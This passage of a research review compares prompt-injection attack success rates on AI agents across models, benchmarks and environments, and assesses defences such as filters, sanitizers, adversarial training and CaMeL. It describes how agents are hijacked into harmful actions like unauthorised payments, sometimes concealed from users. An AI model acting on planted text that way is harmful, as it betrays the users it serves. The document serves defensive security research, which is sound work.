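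| Sonnet 5 | 0.30 | 19.47 | 2.25 | 0.28 |

The levels vary enormously. Opus 5's rate is 0.18% in one column and 90.93% in another.

The rankings agree somewhat better. The four models rank in the same order in the earlier coding test and the browser test, which would happen by chance one time in 24. In computer use, Sonnet 5 drops from first to third, but that result depends on few scenarios. The successful attacks on Sonnet 5 came from 4 of the 14 scenarios, and those on Opus 5 came from one.

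Changing the attacker also changed how the models ranked. On the same 40 coding scenarios, Opus 5 was second best against the earlier version of Shade and worst against the stronger one. When two environments rank models differently, the difference may therefore come from the attacks rather than the environments.

No environment was consistently the weakest, either. Tool use had the highest attack success rate in the Arena. In September's version of Gray Swan's benchmark, which uses fixed attacks from its competitions, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in tool use, even with 15 attempts. The success rate was 0.3% in coding and 4.1% in computer use. Against Shade, Fable 5.1 did far worse in coding than in computer use.

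### When rankings hold

Comparisons between successive models from the same developer give the most consistent results. Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5 in every column of the table, though only slightly in the first. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. Earlier in the year, Claude Mythos Preview had improved on its predecessors in coding, computer use and browser use, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on its results. In computer use, the first attack succeeded 0.43% of the time on Mythos Preview, 12.0% on Sonnet 4.6 and 17.8% on Opus 4.6. In browser use, the rates were 0.68%, 55.41% and 80.41%.

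Better training may improve resistance in several environments at once. But developers also run their own tests on each new model before release and can fix whatever got worse, so consistent gains on those tests don't guarantee gains in environments they never tested.

In other comparisons, the ranking of models by resistance sometimes held across environments and sometimes changed. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.6-Luna was easier to hijack than GPT-5.6-Terra in all seven environments, although each model faced an attacker trained against it. For Wang and colleagues' attacker, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest target, GPT-5.1 was harder and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest, both in the Arena's scenarios and in AgentDojo. But Xie and colleagues found that GPT-5 was more vulnerable than Gemini in some simulated coding agents and less vulnerable in others.

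The Rasch formula accounts for part of this. If each model had a single level of resistance, a harder or easier environment would raise or lower every model's rate without changing their order. Random variation would still swap the order of models with similar resistance. The reversals Xie and colleagues found are harder to explain this way because the gaps were wide in both directions. A model's resistance therefore seems to have a general part and a part that depends on the setup, and a single test can't show how large each part is.

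### Which model did the work?

A commercial agent may also run on different models in different environments. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1 as involving risky cybersecurity or biology, the service can pass it to an older model (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity), and users see the answer as part of the same product.

This affects coding far more than computer use. In the earlier Shade test, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses to coding requests sent to Fable 5.1, and attacks on those requests succeeded 9.77% of the time. Fable 5.1 answered the other 369 itself, and none of those attacks worked. In computer use, only 10% of requests went to Opus 4.8. Comparing the 9.26% attack success rate in coding with the 0.07% rate in computer use therefore mostly means comparing Opus 4.8 writing code with Fable 5.1 using a computer.

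The stronger Shade produced the same pattern. Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests, including every one in which an attack succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests directly and was never hijacked. That doesn't prove Fable 5.1 is immune in coding, because the classifier determined which requests it received. Attacks that looked harmless enough to get past the classifier may also have been less effective.

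Sonnet 5 had no such fallback in the earlier coding test, so its figures there describe one model. Even for this one model, which environment looks more dangerous depends on the attacker. When Anthropic used the earlier Shade for coding, Sonnet 5 was more vulnerable in computer use (2.25%) than in coding (0.30%), but the stronger Shade raised its coding rate to 19.47%.

Added defences can change the ranking again. Without Anthropic's injection safeguards, Sonnet 5 was the most resistant model in the coding test by a wide margin. With them, the stronger Shade succeeded in 12.80% of attempts against Fable 5.1, 15.76% against Sonnet 5, 18.21% against Opus 5 and 34.09% against Fable 5. The safeguards cut the attack success rate by four fifths for Opus 5 but only a fifth for Sonnet 5. In the browser test, Anthropic's strongest safeguards reduced the rate to zero for three of the models, and only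 one attack succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic's browser product always runs some of these safeguards, so its users can't have the undefended configuration that was tested.

### More than fifty simulated services

Anthropic's tests cover a few broad environments, nearly always with its own models. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a wider comparison in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*. They built working copies of more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal, in 14 domains such as finance and customer service. An automated attacker refined its attacks against a stand-in agent, and people reviewed the results. The collection has 3,876 attack tasks, each with a program that checks whether the harmful action took place.

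The researchers tested models together with their agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools. Indirect attacks succeeded most often against agents built with Google's ADK, at a rate of 55.7%. Anthropic's Claude Code was the most robust overall, but attacks on it still succeeded more than 25% of the time.

Communication services such as Gmail, WhatsApp and calendars were much more exposed than PayPal, online shops and travel booking. Chen and colleagues attribute this to their richer, constantly changing exchanges. They also found that agents often ignored even obvious injections in the tool descriptions of financial services.

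This partly matches the results from AgentDojo, where Slack was the easiest environment to attack and travel was among the hardest in several tests. But agents aren't always more careful when money is involved. In AgentDojo, Yin and colleagues hijacked GPT-5.6-Luna more often in banking than in travel or the office workspace. A label such as "finance" is therefore a poor guide to the risk, which also depends on the tools, the user's task and where the attacker's text appears.

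The ranking of agents also changed with the route of the attack. The agent OpenClaw resisted injections in tool descriptions much better than agents built with OpenAI's or Google's framework. Across the frameworks, injections through tools and skill files worked more often than those in ordinary content such as emails. An agent that resists injections in web pages may therefore still be easy to hijack through a new plug-in.

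Some of these differences may have little to do with whether the model recognises an attack. Agents built with OpenAI's and Google's frameworks often refused only after carrying out the harmful action. Chen and colleagues think this happens because these agents issue several tool calls in one batch, which leaves little chance to consider the consequences of each. The same model might refuse in time if it made one call at a time. Because the agents differed in both model and framework, their rates can't be attributed to either one alone.

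### More capable models

Developers publish ability scores for every new model, but the Arena results don't establish whether general ability predicts resistance. The correlation between a model's score on the science test GPQA Diamond and its attack success rate was −0.31, so higher-scoring models tended to be slightly harder to hijack, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.3). With 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.7 and +0.3, so the link could be fairly strong or absent.

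Dziemian and colleagues saw a clearer pattern within model families, where more capable models were more resistant. Opus 4.5 was more resistant than Sonnet 4.5, which was more resistant than Haiku 4.5, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was more resistant than the less capable Nova 1 Premier. The pattern did not last in the Claude family. Opus 4.6 was easier to hijack than Sonnet 4.6 in both computer use and browser use, and Sonnet 5 was more resistant than Opus 5 in three of the four columns of Anthropic's September results. Greater ability can also help the attacker, because a capable agent can complete complicated attacks that a less capable one would fail to carry out.

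### What a percentage measures

Published attack success rates for Opus 4.5 include 0.5% in the Arena, 8.0% in Anthropic's browser test and 63% after 100 attempts in a Gray Swan benchmark. The tests differed in more than their environments, so these rates don't show how much more dangerous browsers are than the Arena's environments. The Arena counted every contestant's draft, the browser test used an adaptive automated attacker, and the 63% is the chance that at least one of 100 attempts works.

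The definition of success matters as much. Most of the Arena's scenarios required the agent to carry out the harmful action and also hide it from the user. Attacks got Gemini 2.5 Pro to take the action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the check on its reply. For Opus 4.5, only 23.7% passed the second check, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. Counting actions alone would shrink the gap between the two models from a factor of 17 to about 8. A bank that cares whether money left the account should use the rates for actions alone, because the money leaves whether or not the agent discloses the transfer.

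Two models can look almost equally vulnerable by the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeds, even when their success rates per attempt differ widely. The stronger Shade succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on Fable 5.1 and 19.47% on Sonnet 5, but with 200 attempts it found at least one successful attack in 38 of the 40 scenarios on Fable 5.1 and 36 on Sonnet 5. The count by scenario matters more if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and the rate per attempt matters more if a failed attack raises an alarm.

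A benchmark can change between reports even if its name stays the same. In July 2026, Opus 5 had a 2.0% chance of being hijacked at least once in 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. In September, Anthropic reported 4.8%. That report added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Gray Swan, which runs the test, now left Claude's fallback to older models switched on. Either change could have raised the rate. In browser use, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. In September, attacks succeeded in 7 of 110 scenarios without safeguards and in none with the strongest safeguards.

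Reasoning settings also have different effects in different environments. Turning reasoning off raised Opus 5's rate in computer use from 0.18% to 3.57%. In coding, it raised the rate from 2.68% to 3.61% against the earlier Shade, but lowered it from 90.93% to 84.94% against the stronger one. Gray Swan also found that some runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had used reasoning, so older comparisons of this kind for Claude 5 models are unreliable.

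Differences in testing also complicate comparisons between companies. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tests other developers' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards, but tests Claude without injection-specific safeguards. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 was not tested on the computer-use scenarios, where most successful attacks on Fable 5.1 occurred. Still, the gaps are large. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time on Fable 5.1, 9.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash and between 24% and 53% on most other companies' models.

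The fallback results show that a low success rate for fixed attacks may be a poor predictor of how well a model resists a determined attacker. In Gray Swan's benchmark, where the fallback happened mostly in coding scenarios, only one of 1,653 attacks succeeded when an older model answered in place of Fable 5.1. When Shade, a stronger attacker, was used in coding, about nine in ten of the attempts that reached Opus 4.8 succeeded.

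## Do defences keep working in new environments and against new attacks?

Most defences that work by recognising attacks do much worse once attackers revise their texts, and some also do badly when developers move them from chatbots to agents. Designs that limit what an agent may do with untrusted text hold up better. But someone has to write new rules for each environment, and agents that follow those rules usually complete fewer tasks.

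### Defences that looked nearly perfect

Developers usually test a defence against a fixed list of attack texts. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead used adaptive attacks, which they revised in response to the defence. They tested 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection. The originally reported attack success rate was near zero for most of the 12, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

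The defences failed against adaptive attacks regardless of how they worked. One defence marked parts of the prompt to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text, and another repeated the user's request after the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, static attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a language model that Meta trained to resist injection, static attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive attacks 96%. Four more defences were filters, separate programs that screen what the model reads or writes. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard.

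These attackers had plenty of computing power, and when they attacked a filter they could see its confidence that each text was an attack. Most criminals would lack these advantages. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether an attacker could break each defence at all, not what resources that would take, so their figures don't predict how often real attacks would succeed. But stronger attacks than their automated ones are possible. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who collectively succeeded in every case on a selected set of scenarios and defences, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases.

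### Filters against a weaker attacker

An attacker with far less information can also get past many filters. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with an attacker that didn't know which defence it faced. A language model revised each injection over six rounds, and its only feedback was the number of user requests the injection had hijacked. The same text had to work for every request that led the agent to the same content, since a real attacker rarely knows what the user asked for. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the agent, running on GPT-4o-mini, carried out the attacker's task.

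| Defence | How it works | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | A classifier screens tool results | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| ProtectAI | A classifier screens tool results | 7.2 | 15.4 |
| DataFilter | A language model removes suspicious text from tool results | 12.6 | 33.4 |
| DRIFT | A program limits the agent to planned actions, and a language model looks for conflicts with the user's task | 2.6 | 6.4 |

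The adaptive attack succeeded in 52.4% of cases with no defence and 28% with PIGuard, so the filter stopped nearly half of the attacks that would have got through. But this attacker was limited. The other two published success rates against PIGuard are 0% for static attacks and 71% for the well-equipped attacker, so the results depend as much on the attacker as on the filter.

A filter's score also depends on the model behind it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the adaptive attack got past PIGuard in 4.6% of cases. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the static attack succeeded in 0.3% of cases with no defence. A developer who tested a useless filter on Haiku with that attack would record a nearly perfect result, and might install the filter in front of a weaker model.

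With either PIGuard or ProtectAI, agents also completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks on every model tested. The filters removed harmless content that the agents needed, such as the details of a bill. A company that looked only at attack success rates would miss this problem, because blocking an agent's email also makes the agent very hard to hijack through email.

### Vague requests

The more a user leaves to the agent, the easier the agent is to hijack. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks into three kinds. In the most precise, the user gives the action and every detail, such as a new address to save. In the second kind, the user names the action but leaves some details, such as the amount of a bill, to a document. In the vaguest, the user leaves the action itself to outside content, such as by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address.

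On GPT-4o-mini without a defence, the static attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases with the vaguest tasks, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two kinds of task. Good filters seemed to close this gap, but it reappeared under adaptive attacks. Against PIGuard, adaptive attacks succeeded in 54.2% of cases with the vaguest tasks and 17.3% with the most precise. If the user has told the agent to do what a page says, an injection can pass as ordinary content, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands may miss it.

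A filter's score may therefore not hold for different users, even if the model and the attacker stay the same. A filter that protects a banking agent whose customers type exact amounts and account numbers could do much worse in a personal assistant that people tell to "sort out my inbox". Ma and colleagues think most real requests are of the less precise kinds.

### When a simple filter gets a perfect score

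The tests can be too easy. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) built a simple sanitizer, a language model that removes suspicious instructions from each tool result before the agent reads it, and didn't tune it for any particular benchmark. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, it cut the success rate of a standard static attack from 57.7% to zero, while the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell only from 83.0% to 74.1%. With the sanitizer in place, attacks also never succeeded on Tau-bench, a set of conversational tasks to which the researchers had added data-theft attempts.

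They concluded that the sanitizer worked well, but that the benchmarks were too weak to show much. The attacks were feeble, and some of the scoring was wrong. Agent Security Bench, for example, counts an attack as successful whenever the agent calls one of the attacker's tools, even if the tool does something harmless. This partly explains why attacks had a 16.3% success rate against the sanitizer on that benchmark. InjecAgent doesn't measure whether the agent can still do its job, so a filter that deleted everything would get a perfect score.

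The criticism of the benchmarks is more convincing than the perfect scores. AutoDojo's adaptive attacker nearly tripled the attack success rate against DataFilter, which works much like the sanitizer. A sanitizer is a language model that reads the attacker's words, so it can make the same kinds of mistake as the model it protects.

### Chat filters in front of agents

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *INFUSE* that filters built for chatbots did little to protect agents. Their benchmark has 40 realistic jobs for agents that work through a command line, such as fixing errors or deploying software. The injections appear in places such as files, file names and program output. To compare defences, the researchers ran 20 attacks on five models, using up to ten of the jobs on which agents were easiest to hijack. A language model judged whether the injection had influenced what the agent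 did.

| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Llama Guard (chat-safety classifier) | 44.0% |
| Qwen Guard (chat-safety classifier) | 43.8% |
| Rewording what the agent reads | 41.9% |
| Labelled markers around what the agent reads | 25.7% |
| Explicit instructions to ignore injections | 14.3% |

The comparison is slightly uneven because four of the five models were tested with the last three defences on only seven of the jobs. But the gap between the chat filters and the explicit instructions is so large that this unevenness probably doesn't explain it.

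The filters may perform poorly because open-source filters are trained on chat-style text rather than the contents of tool results, as Dingeto and Leeney (2026) point out in *AgentRedBench*. They may also be designed to detect the wrong kind of content. A chat-safety classifier detects harmful content such as threats or instructions for making weapons, but an injection may contain only a request to upload a file or change a setting, which would be fine if it came from the user.

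The explicit instructions may not work as well against adaptive attacks, because the attacks in INFUSE didn't adapt to the defences. Nasr and colleagues found that similar prompt-based defences stopped nearly all static attacks but almost no adaptive ones. The instructions also affected task completion differently across models, raising the share of jobs completed by 42.4 percentage points on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but lowering it by 16.9 points on Gemma 3 12B. Another defence, rewording what the agent read, made hijacking slightly more common on two of the five models.

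### Training on more attacks

Developers can also use adversarial training, which means retraining the model on successful attacks. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) describes an experiment by a team from three universities in Canada, China and Sweden, which suggests that a larger collection of attacks does not necessarily give better protection.

The researchers ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked the model on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer hijacked it on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each collection of attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. Against whichever of the three worked best, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection was hijacked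 on 19 of 40 tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's was hijacked on 11.

The proposed cause is that once an attack program finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it on task after task. Both programs include checks meant to force variety, but these measure differences in wording, and a program can satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Thousands of the attacks may therefore be versions of the same few ideas. The researchers' own measure of variety supports this, since both collections stopped gaining much variety early on.

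The evidence is thin, however. If the two copies were equally resistant and the tasks were independent, a gap as large as 19 to 11 would still occur about one time in ten. The larger collection did worse in three of the four setups, but if each setup were equally likely to favour either collection, it would do worse in at least three of them 31% of the time. Different programs also generated the two collections, so they differed in more than size and variety.

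The experiment casts doubt on the common practice of advertising a defence by the number of attacks it was tested or trained on. It does not show that adversarial training makes a model worse than no training. The researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already hijacked the original Qwen3-4B on every one, so both copies had probably improved.

The same team built a system called PIPETTE, which sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attack program an extra reward for finding a new one. It then trains the agent to check before each action whether that action serves the user's request. Off-the-shelf attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against agents trained this way. Attackers who could revise their texts over about 250 tries hijacked these agents on up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks. The retrained Qwen3-4B also completed slightly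 more ordinary tasks than the original (64.95% compared with 61.86%). PIPETTE changes both the attacks and what the agent learns to do about them, so we can't tell from these results how much of the improvement came from the variety of attacks.

### Counting techniques instead of attacks

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, argue that tests should report how many different techniques succeed, as well as how often attacks succeed. Their reasoning is that an attacker needs only one technique that works, so an agent is only as safe as its resistance to the technique it handles worst:

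lowest resistance among the techniques tested ≥ lowest resistance among all techniques

Suppose an agent resists 95% of attacks that claim authority but only 50% of attacks that imitate the user. A test that used only attacks claiming authority would give a resistance rate of 95%, no matter how many it included.

Even an adaptive attacker can overlook a more effective technique. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. The model withstood only 36% when the attacker was restricted to imitating the structure of a conversation. The general attacker could also have used that technique, but evidently didn't use it enough.

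A lower success rate also doesn't always mean fewer distinct vulnerabilities. In another study they cite, a search that kept exploiting known tricks had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that kept looking for new tricks had a success rate of 40.0% and found 81. In the same study, PIGuard reduced the success rate more than two other defences did, but it removed only 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities and didn't reduce the number of attack methods that worked.

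The researchers' attack program, AutoPI, works through a published list of 34 techniques grouped into six classes. On AgentDojo, the benchmark's own static attack hijacked Qwen3.6-35B in 10.4% of cases, while AutoPI succeeded in more than 70%. AutoPI used over 90% of the techniques at least once, while none of the attack programs they compared it with used more than 65%. That comparison favours AutoPI because the same list guides its search and determines its score. The researchers added checks for this, including a measure of variety that doesn't use the list.

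The list is also only one of many ways to classify attacks, and nobody knows whether it is complete. It can still reveal large gaps in how defences are tested. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the agent benchmarks researchers usually use cover only two to four of the six classes.

A defence developed for one channel, such as tool results, can also leave a model exposed to injections through another. Damianakis and Psounis report that when Anthropic trained a model to recognise injections in tool results, early versions became more likely to follow instructions planted in text the user had pasted in. Yu and colleagues found that edits to models' internal activity that stopped attacks through one channel did little against attacks through others.

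### Training against an attacker that keeps learning

Training a model on a fixed list of attacks may be the wrong approach. Nasr and colleagues draw this lesson from image classifiers, where adversarial training gave meaningful protection only when a program kept making new attacks as the classifier learned. Even then, the training protected only against the kinds of attack the program could make.

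OpenAI has applied this idea using about as much computing power as some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that learned by competing with a varied group of defending models, which were learning at the same time. Its attacks worked in environments, on models and with agent software that it hadn't trained on, and OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. The variety of opponents seems to matter because, according to Damianakis and Psounis, GPT-Red had settled on a narrow set of strategies when it trained against a single defender.

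OpenAI's public summary *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used tests of robustness, so those tests can no longer measure improvement. Yet the attacking model that Yin and colleagues trained hijacked GPT-5.6-Terra in almost half of cases within ten tries. Training against one very strong attacker didn't protect GPT-5.6 from a different attacker that had trained against it, though GPT-5.6 may well be much more resistant than its predecessors, as OpenAI says.

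### SecAlign in the Arena

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena tested 13 models and provides an independent check on one trained to resist injection, SecAlign-70B, the larger version of Meta SecAlign. Its developers had trained the original SecAlign on just two simple types of attack and reported that it also resisted stronger attacks it hadn't seen.

SecAlign did not stand out in the competition. Dziemian and colleagues grouped it with the open models, which they describe as generally less robust than the Claude and GPT models. Their collection includes 217 successful attacks on SecAlign, compared with 211 on Kimi K2 and 253 on DeepSeek V3.1, two other models that couldn't take part in the screen-based scenarios. Since the collection has at most nine attacks per scenario, contestants must have hijacked SecAlign in at least 25 scenarios. They hijacked Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 scenarios in the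 main rounds, even though it faced more scenarios than SecAlign.

This shows that the 2% reported for SecAlign on AgentDojo's static attacks was a poor guide to how well it would do when people could write new ones. It doesn't prove that the training was useless, because the competition didn't include the same model without it, and an untrained version might have done far worse. *David vs. Goliath* (Kachman, 2026) also found that conversational attacks developed on a Qwen model succeeded in 39.2% of attempts against a smaller version, SecAlign-8B, though those attacks were closer to jailbreaks than to injections.

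### Limiting what untrusted text can do

Dziemian and colleagues concluded from the Arena that better training isn't enough and that developers should also restrict what untrusted text can make an agent do. CaMeL, which two of AgentDojo's developers helped create, is designed to do this.

CaMeL separates planning from reading untrusted text. One model receives the user's request but none of the untrusted text, and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second model extracts information from the untrusted text but can't call any tools. A custom interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks every tool call against a set of rules.

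Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the electricity bill in an email. The plan is to find the email, extract the account number and amount, and make the payment. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger, the agent won't forward it, because the plan has no forwarding step and the model that read the email can't add one. This protection doesn't require any model to notice the attack, so rewording the instruction doesn't help the attacker, even if the new version is more persuasive or imitates the user better.

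A fake bill is harder to stop because the plan includes a payment, and the attacker only has to supply the account number. CaMeL records that the number came from an email, but whether it blocks the payment depends on its rules. The attack fails if the rules allow payments only to accounts the user has approved, but succeeds if they allow payments to any account named in a bill. Ma and colleagues therefore describe CaMeL and ROPE, a similar design, as immune to reworded injections "whenever their policies are correctly specified".

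This guarantee should carry over well from one model to another. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that CaMeL adds rules around the model without changing it, so a company can use it even with a closed model that it can't retrain. If the company switches suppliers, the same rules still apply.

Moving a defence to a new environment takes more work because someone has to decide which tools can do damage, which sources to trust and which information may go to whom. Rules for an email agent don't settle whether a coding agent may install a package that a web page recommends. Mistakes in the rules can also be hard to find in advance. *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that Python's flexibility makes programs difficult to analyse before they run, which prevents strong guarantees about where information will flow.

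### What restrictions cost

These designs also make agents less useful. Bhagwatkar and colleagues cite published results in which an agent with CaMeL completed 53.6% of AgentDojo's tasks when nobody was attacking it. In their own tests, an undefended agent completed 83.0%. They couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so the comparison is rough. Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL gave the best protection overall, but that it also reduced completed tasks more than any other defence on four of their five models.

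With an injection in every case, the agent with CaMeL completed more tasks than the undefended agent (54.5% versus 50.0%), because hijacked agents often fail to do what their users wanted. Most emails and web pages contain no injection, however, so the comparison without attacks matters more for most companies.

Some of the lost usefulness comes from the same restrictions that provide the security. An agent can't plan how to do everything on a to-do list before it has read the list. On many of these vague tasks, DRIFT and Progent, another design that restricts tool calls, gave the agent permission only to read, so it couldn't carry out what the list asked for. Both kinds of attack succeeded at most 11% of the time against DRIFT, Progent and ROPE, even on the vaguest tasks.

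The three designs differ in how much they reduce task completion. DRIFT lowered the share of tasks completed by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and by 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5, while Progent and ROPE lowered it by at most 7. The designs also differ in how much they depend on a model's judgement. DRIFT uses a language model to decide whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, and adaptive attacks more than doubled the attack success rate against it on all three main models. The rates stayed below 10%, but this check can fail in the same way as a filter.

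### Which results carry over

A low success rate for static attacks is the result least likely to hold in a new setting. It may be due to the filter, the model behind it or the age of the attacks, and a determined attacker can change the attacks immediately. A high rate is more informative, since an attacker could simply reuse the same texts, but this too depends on the agent's software. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of task and attack that had hijacked agents in a simple command-line setup and replayed them in Claude Code or Codex CLI, with the same model. Only 102 (22.4%) worked again. Some of the others probably failed by chance, because the researchers replayed only attacks that had already succeeded once. Still, a company that installed a filter and changed its agent software in the same week could easily credit the filter with an improvement that came from the software.

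Adaptive tests are better for comparing defences than for predicting how often attacks will succeed. In AutoDojo, the designs that restrict actions kept attack success rates low on every model, while the rate against PIGuard varied from under 5% to 28%. Similarly, rough rankings of models' own resistance changed less between environments than the percentages did. A comparison of defences is most useful if it covers many attack techniques and the kinds of vague request real users make.

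CaMeL's central guarantee, that untrusted text can't add a step to the plan, follows from how the software works and should hold wherever a developer builds it correctly. Whether the planned steps are safe depends on the rules for that environment, so the developer has to check those rules again after adding a tool or source of data. The developer also has to measure the effect on usefulness for each model and job, because a defence that makes one agent fail a few more tasks can stop another from doing its work.
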